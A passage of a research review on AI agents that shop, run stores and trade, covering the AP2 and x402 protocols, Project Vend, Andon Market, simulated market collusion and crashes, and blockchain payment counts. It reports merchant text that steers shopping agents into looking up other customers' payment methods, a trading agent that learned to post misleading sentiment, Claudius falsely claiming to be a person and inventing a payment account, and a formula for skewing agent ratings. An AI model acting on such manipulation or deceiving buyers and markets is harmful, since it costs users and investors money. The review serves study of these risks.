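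Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on the sample software Google publishes with version 0.2 of AP2. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls its own product descriptions. Misleading text led the agent to look up another customer's payment method in 90% of trials and to produce a signed basket that didn't match the shop's listing in 56%. In 73%, a false factual claim led it to choose a more expensive product than the user needed.

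These rates are probably near the top of the range. The researchers refined the wording over several rounds before the final measurements, and they used the small, inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that the sample agents run on by default. The sample agent they tested also leaves the limits in its mandates empty. Google supplies a second sample agent that restricts payees and prices, but Louck and colleagues have not yet fully tested how it responds to false product claims.

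Such claims worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study, including more capable ones that refused injected instructions. Training a model to reject a plausible statement about a product is harder than training it to reject an order in the product description, because reading such statements is part of shopping. It does seem possible, since one of two models from other companies fell for the claims only 1.2% of the time. But newer models are not always more resistant. The newer of two Flash-Lite models fell for the claims 73% of the time, compared with 23% for the older one.

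Louck and colleagues propose checking the transaction and mostly ignoring the merchant's text. The agent could obtain payment details only for the logged-in customer, and every line of the signed basket would have to match a product and price in the listing. In their tests, these checks stopped both the lookups of other people's payment methods and the altered baskets, without rejecting a legitimate purchase. The checks can't stop the agent from choosing a product based on a false claim, because the resulting basket still matches the listing. For that case, they propose asking the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the user has set no budget. A user with a budget would not be asked, so a merchant could still persuade the agent to spend up to the limit.

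All of this work relies on test systems. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so the study used a purpose-built testbed with five demonstrations covering eight high-risk threats and ways to reduce them. Such demonstrations show that a failure is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

With x402, the risk often falls on the seller. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol's official software kits and one live service, and found several ways for a dishonest buyer to get more than it paid for. Most of the flaws arise because checking a payment, delivering the goods and settling the transfer are separate steps that can become inconsistent with one another. The researchers informed the vendors and proposed a remedy for each flaw.

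They also proved that charging only for the visible answer cannot fully work when a seller's AI model does a lot of hidden reasoning before it replies. No price can both be fair to honest buyers and firmly limit the losses from buyers whose requests trigger large amounts of reasoning.

### Shops with real goods

An agent running a shop has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, while a benchmark task ends when the agent files its report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, have run several trials with real goods and money.

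In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius, which was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails.

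Claudius lost money, largely by charging too little. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to customers who argued. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed, but it was offering discounts again within days. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At the end of March it began to claim that it was a person, and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what had caused this.

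Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a business that did better than in the first phase. It had machines in New York and London as well as San Francisco, and very few weeks lost money by the end. The agent, Claudius, now ran on newer models (Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5). It could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

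Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive", which was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment roughly eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. This is some evidence that an AI supervisor may have the same faults as the agent it supervises.

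It is hard to tell which change produced the improvement, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and its employees were getting tired of haggling. The agents also still needed human help. They were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

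Throughout the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to buy everything through a person. The better results therefore came from an agent with a human check on its spending.

Andon Labs removed some of these restrictions in 2026. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. (This Luna runs on a Claude model and is unrelated to GPT-6 Luna.) The agent chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and recruited the staff. Early coverage was critical, and SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) also noted that nothing had a price tag. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*,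 2026).

After about five months, the San Francisco shop had $60,000 left of its $100,000. An SFGATE reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A human manager might have lost as much, since many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no similar human-run shop to compare it with.

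The division of work between the agent, Luna, and the shop's staff is also not clear-cut. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, to avoid leaving the sales floor empty, and Luna has repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still considers Luna a decent manager.

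In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. The agent issued warnings and arranged training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. One of the founders thought that a human boss would have acted much sooner. A spending limit or a signed mandate would not have caught this error, because the agent failed to act rather than making a bad purchase.

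### From an error rate to a loss

A good test gives the rate at which an agent makes a certain mistake when it meets a certain situation. An operator who wants to know the likely cost also needs to know how often the situation comes up. For repeat charges at the original price, the expected loss is

*S* × *q* × *r*,

where *S* is the agent's spending, *q* is the share of that spending for which a seller demands a second payment, and *r* is the chance that the agent pays it. Agent Money Benchmark puts *r* at 48% across all its models. An agent that spends $1,000 a month would then lose 48 cents if *q* is one in a thousand, and $48 if it is one in ten. Nobody has measured *q* in a real market, and it would probably rise if sellers found that asking twice worked. The same gap separates the 73% success rate of false product claims from any estimate of what shoppers lose to them, since that depends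 on how many merchants make such claims.

These experiments also leave out most of the people who might bear losses, often for good reason. The simulated sellers can't go out of business, and Claudius's customers in the San Francisco office knew they were part of a trial. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the workers at its shop directly, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. An employer without those safeguards could expose its staff to harms that this trial can't measure.

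Slow harms are also easy to miss. Luna let the lateness continue for months before Andon Labs stepped in, and a benchmark made of short, separate tasks can't detect a mistake like that. Most of these trials put one agent in charge of one budget, so they can't show what happens when thousands of agents respond to the same prices and to each other.

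## Simulated markets: do trading agents collude, herd or cause crashes?

Researchers use simulated markets to study how trading agents affect each other, because testing thousands of agents on a real exchange would put other people's money at risk. In a simulation, they can also run the same hour of trading hundreds of times and change one thing each time.

### How a simulated market works

Most simulations have three kinds of participants. Informed traders know something about what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and stand in for people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of the orders and sets the price. In the standard model, which the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, the market maker sees only the total of all orders and can't tell who knows what. The price moves in proportion to that total:

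price change = λ × (informed orders + noise orders),

where λ is the price impact of each share. An informed trader who buys heavily therefore drives up the price it pays.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a version with two informed traders. To put their model into dollars, suppose a share is worth $1 more than usual, only these two traders know it, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by about 47 cents. If they compete, each buys 707 shares, the price rises by 67 cents on average, and each makes $236. If each bought only 530 shares, the price would rise by 50 cents and each would make $265. But a trader who expects its rival to buy 530 does best by buying about 795, which earns it $298 and leaves the rival with $199. Because each trader is tempted to break the restraint that benefits both, economists usually expect collusion to need an agreement or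 a credible threat of punishment.

### Learning algorithms that stop competing

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders with Q-learning algorithms, which are much simpler than language models. A Q-learner keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each action, it adjusts the score based on the profit. At first it often acts at random, and later it nearly always picks the action with the highest score. The two traders in the main experiments could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit. They still ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than competitors should. Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

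The first is a price trigger, which appears when there is little noise and prices follow the asset's value only loosely. If one trader buys too much, the price moves further than news about the asset can explain. The other trader responds by trading aggressively, which cuts both traders' profits, so each learns to avoid this. The researchers proved that rational human traders could sustain the same arrangement, and that it breaks down when noise is high or prices follow value closely.

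The algorithms also earned extra profit in noisy markets, because of a flaw in how they learn. The profit on a large order depends heavily on what the noise traders happen to do. After a run of bad luck, an algorithm's score for large orders drops and it stops placing them, so it never gets the later results that would correct the score. A run of good luck has no lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing large orders and later results bring the score back down. Over millions of rounds, both algorithms give up on large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the extra profits appeared at low and high levels of noise but not at levels in between.

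With price triggers, the agents' profits come mainly from long-term investors who pay little attention to news, and with the learning flaw they come mainly from noise traders. In both cases the market also becomes less liquid and its prices less informative, which harms everyone who uses those prices.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton researchers themselves rule out any agreement or intent. The dispute is partly about words, since economists have long used "tacit collusion" to mean high profits without an agreement. The objection also raises the question of whether anyone would punish a trader who deviated from the others' behavior.

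Tran and Yu tested this directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In their main trading test, Q-learners got 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, yet the rival never reacted to the cheating, which earned the cheater an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. When they let the algorithms also update the scores of actions they had not taken, the effect disappeared. These results fit the learning-flaw account, but they don't refute the price-trigger account, because Tran and Yu used Kyle's original market, where prices are efficient enough that the theory already predicts triggers will fail.

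The two mechanisms probably call for different remedies. A rival with better software could exploit traders who wrongly avoid large orders, so competition might solve that problem. Dou and colleagues doubt this, because the other traders would upgrade in response and leave everyone with very little profit. Their argument seems weak when the rival is a newcomer, who has no existing profit to protect.

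### Do language models collude?

In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues reported that language models setting prices for competing sellers kept prices above the competitive level. They inferred a threat to punish price cuts partly from how one seller's price followed the other's, and partly from the models' written plans. Tran and Yu point out that prices also move together without any such threat. In this pricing game, a seller that only maximises its current profit will respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% of that amount.

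One experiment forced sellers to cheat, and only one of nine language-model pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished it. Just two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions looked like a cartel. Other models charged high prices because they anchored on the numbers they were shown. Multiplying every amount in the market by ten, as a change of currency would, changed how competitive their prices looked, which should not happen if they were following a real strategy. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as a competitive trader should.

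Training can change how agents set prices. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model against two kinds of rival. Those facing a rival that matched their last price learned to keep prices high, while those facing a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. When the researchers paired each kind of agent with itself, both kinds earned cartel profits. Only the agents trained against the undercutting rival would have punished a partner for cutting its price, and only in four of nine training runs. A regulator could not distinguish the two kinds of agent from prices and profits alone.

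### Misleading trend followers and readers

Basic Q-learning only reacts to past results. Newer algorithms also plan, by estimating how today's trade will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies these planning algorithms in a market that includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who can't fully correct a wrong price. When the asset's value rises, the planning algorithms buy together and push the price well above that value. Trend followers then buy too, and the planning algorithms sell to them before the price falls back.

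Coordinating a bubble is harder than coordinating simple restraint. Once the bubble is large, each planner wants to sell before the others do, and if no bubble forms, it is hard to punish whoever broke the plan. The algorithms still found a workable strategy without communicating, provided there was enough trend-following, and they profited at the trend followers' expense. Goldstein describes both this research and the collusion study as work in progress.

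A trader can also move a price by influencing what people read. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning algorithm control of a language model that writes social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the algorithm chooses how many shares to buy or sell and how positive its next post should be, and the language model writes the post. A second trader reads a sample of posts about once a minute and buys or sells according to their overall mood. The algorithm's only reward is the change in the value of its portfolio.

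Nobody told the trading agent to mislead anyone, but it learned to choose moods that influenced the second trader to its own benefit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in profit at about 50%. Pump and dump, which means talking up a share with false claims to sell it, is securities fraud in the United States, so an operator could run an illegal scheme without having asked for one. Byrd kept the feed offline to avoid committing fraud by accident.

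The algorithm's discovery of the tactic is more informative than the size of the gain. Byrd built the second trader to be manipulable, and it had no other source of information. When the algorithm traded without the posts in periods it had not trained on, it lost money on average in five of the nine securities, so a 50% improvement may not be much money.

### Herding by imitation and by reasoning alike

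Traders herd when many of them take the same side at the same time, either because they copy each other or because they reach the same conclusion separately. Language models seem less prone than people to copying, but quite prone to reaching the same conclusion separately.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the investors. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset and can see what others have done. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, but the models mostly relied on theirs. Blockworks' *Thursday Links* reports that the models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. The models could still herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, since following the crowd is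 sometimes the sensible choice.

Results are similar in laboratory markets that reliably produce bubbles among human traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that most language models kept prices close to the asset's real value. The models' final wealth also varied less than people's, a sign that the models were using similar strategies.

Ren and colleagues describe TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 language-model investors in which bubbles appeared. The agents see prices and also hear each other's opinions through a simulated social network. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also finds that language-model traders show many of the patterns economists know from human investors. It suggests that regulators could steady a market through instructions in the agents' prompts.

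Ross, So and colleagues (2026) study models that reason alike in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its value, and treated the rest as the model's error. The variance of a single model's error was 0.021, and averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010. This implies a correlation ρ of about 0.48 between the models' errors, so the average error of a very large group would typically be 69% as large as one model's error.

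The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. If that is right, using models from several companies won't do much to make agents trade differently from one another. But the evidence is weak, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

Ross and colleagues then put the models in a market for 100 rounds. The asset's value began at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. The researchers measured tracking error, the average gap between the price and this value. It fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. When every trader used the same model, tracking error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on how strongly each model traded when the price looked wrong, and Sonnet, the most capable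 of the three, traded the most cautiously.

The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to use a lower figure when trading. If the value rose to $120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at about $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should buy. With language models as the only traders, tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were vague and mixed.

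This was a severe test because every agent received eight comments that all agreed, and nobody contradicted them. Still, it shows how agents' tendency to reason alike can help or harm.

### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for the number of agents at which shared decisions cause a crash. They first gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When a model sold, it nearly always sold the whole position. None of the three was its provider's strongest model.

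The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three models sold in response to the fake press release that, in 2000, cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold in response to a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, while Luna almost always held and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation.

They then built a market for a share worth $100 and filled it with simulated agents that sold as often as these models had. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, so steady selling should lower the price by about $1 for every 80 shares sold per second. One large seller unloading 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50, close to the 2.6% fall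 in the simulation. A group of 400 agents holds the same 120,000 shares but sells nearly all of them within four minutes, at almost 500 a second. This should lower the price by about $6, but the simulated fall was 9.6%, probably because price impact in this market grows as prices become more volatile.

With DeepSeek agents, the false headline made the share price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it did so in every run, whichever of the three models they used. When 400 agents sold, their owners lost 5.2% of their holdings, although the price recovered within minutes. Someone who had bet against the share before posting the headline would have profited. The simulated market has no ordinary investors, so it leaves out the losses of those who might also have sold in those minutes.

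Some agents made crashes worse even when there was no false news. The DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a price fall if they were already losing money. In a simulated crash like that of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so a market full of Luna agents fell no further than one with no agents.

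### Testing the safeguards

Wang and Saxena tested several controls that are enforced outside the model, similar to those that market rules already require for conventional trading algorithms. An automatic freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. A hard limit caps each position and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check blocks any trade on a headline that only one source has reported. The researchers also simulated the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks, which starts when a price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its recent average.

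| Safeguard, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after false headline | Fall after large sale | Fall in 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All except the exchange pause | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

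The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average that defines the band fell along with the price. The freeze worked against all three shocks, but it also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The source check worked perfectly, but the headline it was tested on was designed to have no second source. Real hoaxes have come through a hacked news account and a press release service, and a simple check of the source's name would probably accept both.

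The limit must halt the agent's trading without selling its holdings. Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. This is a sensible precaution for one investor, but when everyone in the simulation used a stop-loss with the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks led to price falls of more than 50%, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the set-up. When the agents' decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the false headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Mixing the three models did not help after the headline, because all three sold in response. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena note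 that this is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts at the broker Robinhood, but those 1,500 would all have to hold the same share and decide as one model does.

Prompts were an unreliable safeguard. Giving the agents five different investor personalities made them less alike and, with 200 agents, reduced crashes after the headline. But with 400 Luna agents, the same personalities raised the share of large sales that became crashes from 0% to 100%. One of the five was a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall. This is a problem for the proposal in *Dissecting AI Trading* to steady markets through prompts, because an instruction that looks harmless for one investor may destabilise the market when a fifth of the agents follow it.

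### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information the agents were given. Ross and colleagues supplied an estimate of the asset's value, and the models improved prices as long as they relied on it. Wang and Saxena gave their models prices, a position and sometimes a headline, but no estimate of value against which to judge whether a fall had gone too far. Real traders are somewhere in between, since they have estimates of value, but these are uncertain and often come from the same analysts.

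Results also depend on the type of trading agent. Q-learners start with no knowledge of markets and learn from millions of trades, which can teach them bad habits such as avoiding large orders. Language models draw on knowledge from their training, and their behavior depends on how their prompts are worded. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) discusses an experiment that compared how the two types decided, as investors, whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default. The language models understood the situation better, but their beliefs differed, which made the outcome harder to predict. Evidence that Q-learners collude is therefore weak evidence about agents built on language models, and reassuring results for language models don't show that a hedge fund's learning algorithm is safe.

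The price rule is a less obvious reason. In the market of Ross and colleagues, the price responds to the average order per trader, so 1,000 identical agents move it no further than ten would. That market can show what happens as the share of language models rises, but not how many would cause a crash. In Wang and Saxena's market, the price responds to every share sold, so adding agents deepens the fall unless value traders are added too. The experiments on copying don't show whether a shared mistake would move prices, because they mainly examine individual decisions.

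### From a simulation to a real market

Language models react to signs of where they are, which weakens Goldstein's argument that researchers can generalize more confidently from experiments on AI agents than from experiments on people. Goldstein's reason, that an algorithm cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory, is plausible for a Q-learner. But when Wang and Saxena replayed a famous false tweet from 2013 about an attack on the White House, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the original hoax. When they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

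Even if an agent behaves identically in a simulation and a live market, the market around it will differ. The algorithms of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but the algorithm would then learn to deal with simulated rivals, and Tran and Yu found that what an agent learns depends on the rival it trains against. Real firms also change their software after losing money, whereas the agents in the crash simulation never learned from a crash.

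Many simulations leave out ordinary costs too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the tests of 80 trading systems and found explicit transaction costs in only 47. Without these costs, a strategy of many small trades may look profitable when it would actually lose money. Some simulator developers are careful not to overstate their results. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), for example, presents its results as evidence about the simulation and does not claim that the simulation fully reproduces cause and effect in a real market.

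Simulations are better for testing safeguards than for predicting crashes. If stop-losses cause a collapse in a simple simulated market, a broker has good reason to test them before giving them to thousands of agents. Estimating the chance of a crash would require knowing how many agents hold the same share, how many read the same news and how often they make decisions. Goldstein says researchers don't have data on which traders use which algorithms. Records from agents that trade with real money can provide a small part of the missing data.

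## Records of agents already paying and trading

The largest body of evidence on agents that spend money is the record of payments on public blockchains. In October 2026, the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) presents this growth as a sign that commerce by AI agents is maturing rapidly. Ling and colleagues examined mostly the same payments, 136.7 million over 280 days, and concluded that the count is a poor guide to adoption.

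### Why payment counts are easy to inflate

An x402 payment can cost the payer almost nothing beyond the sum transferred, because the facilitator usually pays the blockchain fee. If the payer also owns the receiving wallet, it gets that sum back. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,000 in blockchain fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. Operators have a reason to inflate their payment counts, since public rankings order services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto tokens point to rising traffic.

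Wash trading is trading with oneself to fake activity. Analysts try to catch it on exchanges by looking for identical amounts, machine-like timing, very high volume and groups of wallets that share a source of funds. An honest agent can show all of these signs because it is a program, it may buy the same $0.001 service thousands of times, and the company that hosts its wallet may fund all its customers' wallets from one account.

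The remaining useful sign is whether the money ever reaches somebody outside the payer's control. Ling and colleagues traced where the payers' money came from and where the recipients sent it next. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had suspiciously similar addresses, but took care not to group people merely because they used the same exchange. They then sorted the payments into three tiers.

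| Tier | What the records show | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

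Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. A fleet of wallets sent a further 31.6 million payments to a hub belonging to an operator called lnpay. The hub took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the account that had funded the fleet. Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal because the other 2% left the group.

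An internal payment can reflect a real purchase. A company that hosts wallets for its customers might move money between its own accounts each time a customer buys something, and the blockchain would show only the transfers. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. Some of the groups were identified from a single piece of evidence. If the buyers and sellers in all of those groups turned out to be independent, the combined share of the first two tiers would fall from 85% to 72%.

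### How much outside demand there could be

The census can only put limits on the value of genuine purchases. The upper limit, $20.3 million, is everything the researchers could not prove fictitious, including all the internal payments. The lower figure, $187,861, is the part of the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The rest of that money went to unidentified wallets, which could belong to private services or to the payers themselves.

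The upper limit is more than 100 times the lower figure, and even the lower figure is not a true minimum, because a payer and a listed service may share an owner without leaving any link that Ling and colleagues could find. They also trained a model to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour, and it flagged 88% as probably artificial. They left this result out of their limits because the model was trained on human judgements of 438 payers, and the people who made those judgements may have mistaken honest bots for fake ones.

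Other signs suggest a small market. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. The largest lasting fall in traffic began on 1 January 2026, the day the dominant facilitator started charging a fee for each payment. Some of the biggest fleets shut down around the same time, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

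Some of the demand is real. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a company that sells web scraping for a cent per query, and sales teams whose agents pay pennies for contact data. Ling and colleagues also found that customers of listed services were much more active at certain hours of the day, whereas the fictitious payments arrived at a nearly constant rate. This pattern suggests that people's working hours drive at least some of the purchases.

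As further evidence of adoption, Chainalysis reports that half of new wallets now make their first payment within 18 minutes of receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of the active wallets it examined receive another deposit within 30 days. These figures could reflect developers who have come to rely on agents, but a fleet of wallets that exists to pay its own hub would also spend quickly and need regular deposits.

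Industry estimates vary widely. Bloomberg reported $24 million in payments for a single month in early 2026, but a partner at the venture firm a16z found only about $3 million on the blockchain, according to ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at about $15 million. In *Who’s Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counts $52.7 million across three blockchains but considers most of it not agentic and much of it not commerce.

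In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, and describe an active market with about five sellers for every buyer. They carefully checked that each payment was a real x402 transfer, but not whether the buyer and seller had the same owner. A single operator with many receiving wallets would also look like many sellers.

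A regulator should therefore be wary of any rule based on the number of payments, such as one that applies only to services above a certain count. An operator can raise its count almost for free, or lower it by combining many purchases into one transfer. The amount of money that reaches independent sellers would be a better measure, but somebody would need to verify who owns the wallets.

### Registries with few working agents

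The small share of working agents on the ERC-8004 registry suggests that registration counts have a similar weakness. Xiong and colleagues found that on Ethereum, 48% of registrations came from 446 bulk transactions, and 53% of agents never had a registration file. Among entries with usable descriptions, many were near copies, and the 50 most common texts accounted for 77%. Some empty entries may be names reserved for later use, but hardly any agents that were inactive on their first day became active afterwards.

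Gong cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) explains this by arguing that a registry entry means only as much as it costs to create.

The registry also lets agents and their users rate each other. These ratings matter more because a buyer's agent might use them to choose a seller. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, even without having bought anything. On each of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses.

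The registry sets no common scale for ratings either, so one extreme rating can move an average by any amount. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker who wants an average of τ can submit a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × τ − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but not smaller manipulations. One more perfect rating would raise the average above 90 for half of the agents that Xiong and colleagues tested. On Base, submitting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent.

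The ERC-8004 specification warns against relying on the plain average and recommends that users of the registry count only reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found no working system for deciding which reviewers deserve trust. They flagged 91% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated because the reviewers' wallets traced back to shared funders. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents would have no ratings. Shared funding is imperfect evidence of coordination, for the same reason as in the payment census, but many of these reviewers also gave the same scores and labels to agent after agent.

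Newer counts are larger but hard to compare. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains in August 2026. Their figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than the one Xiong and colleagues reported for May, so the two teams must have counted differently. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracking site, listed 1.68 million registrations at the end of October, of which 12% had a readable description. It also reported that ten addresses had written 38% of the ratings it read.

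### What payment records leave out

Blockchain records do not show whether the seller delivered anything or who lost money if something went wrong. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false ratings led anyone to choose a bad seller.

Inflated payment counts would also distort any measurement of harm. Suppose 100 users complained about x402 purchases during the census period. The complaint rate would be 0.7 per million across all 136.7 million payments, but 4.9 per million across the 20.5 million payments in the unattributed tier.

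Problem reports from software developers fill a small part of the gap. Jin and colleagues used language models to classify 377 such reports from projects that connect agents to blockchains. Missing security controls were the most common problem, with 118 reports, including one about a tool that would run any command an agent gave it. Only nine reports concerned payments. In some of these, the seller's software delivered work without collecting the money, and in another it rejected a valid payment. Developers file these reports while they build and test software, so they show faults but not how much anyone lost.

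### 3,505 agents trading real ether

Trading records are more informative about losses, because the result appears in the account. The most detailed come from DX Research Group, a laboratory that built and ran two fleets of trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both fleets. The group was studying its own systems, and the raw data are not public, but the paper includes unflattering results, among them three earlier findings that the group had to retract.

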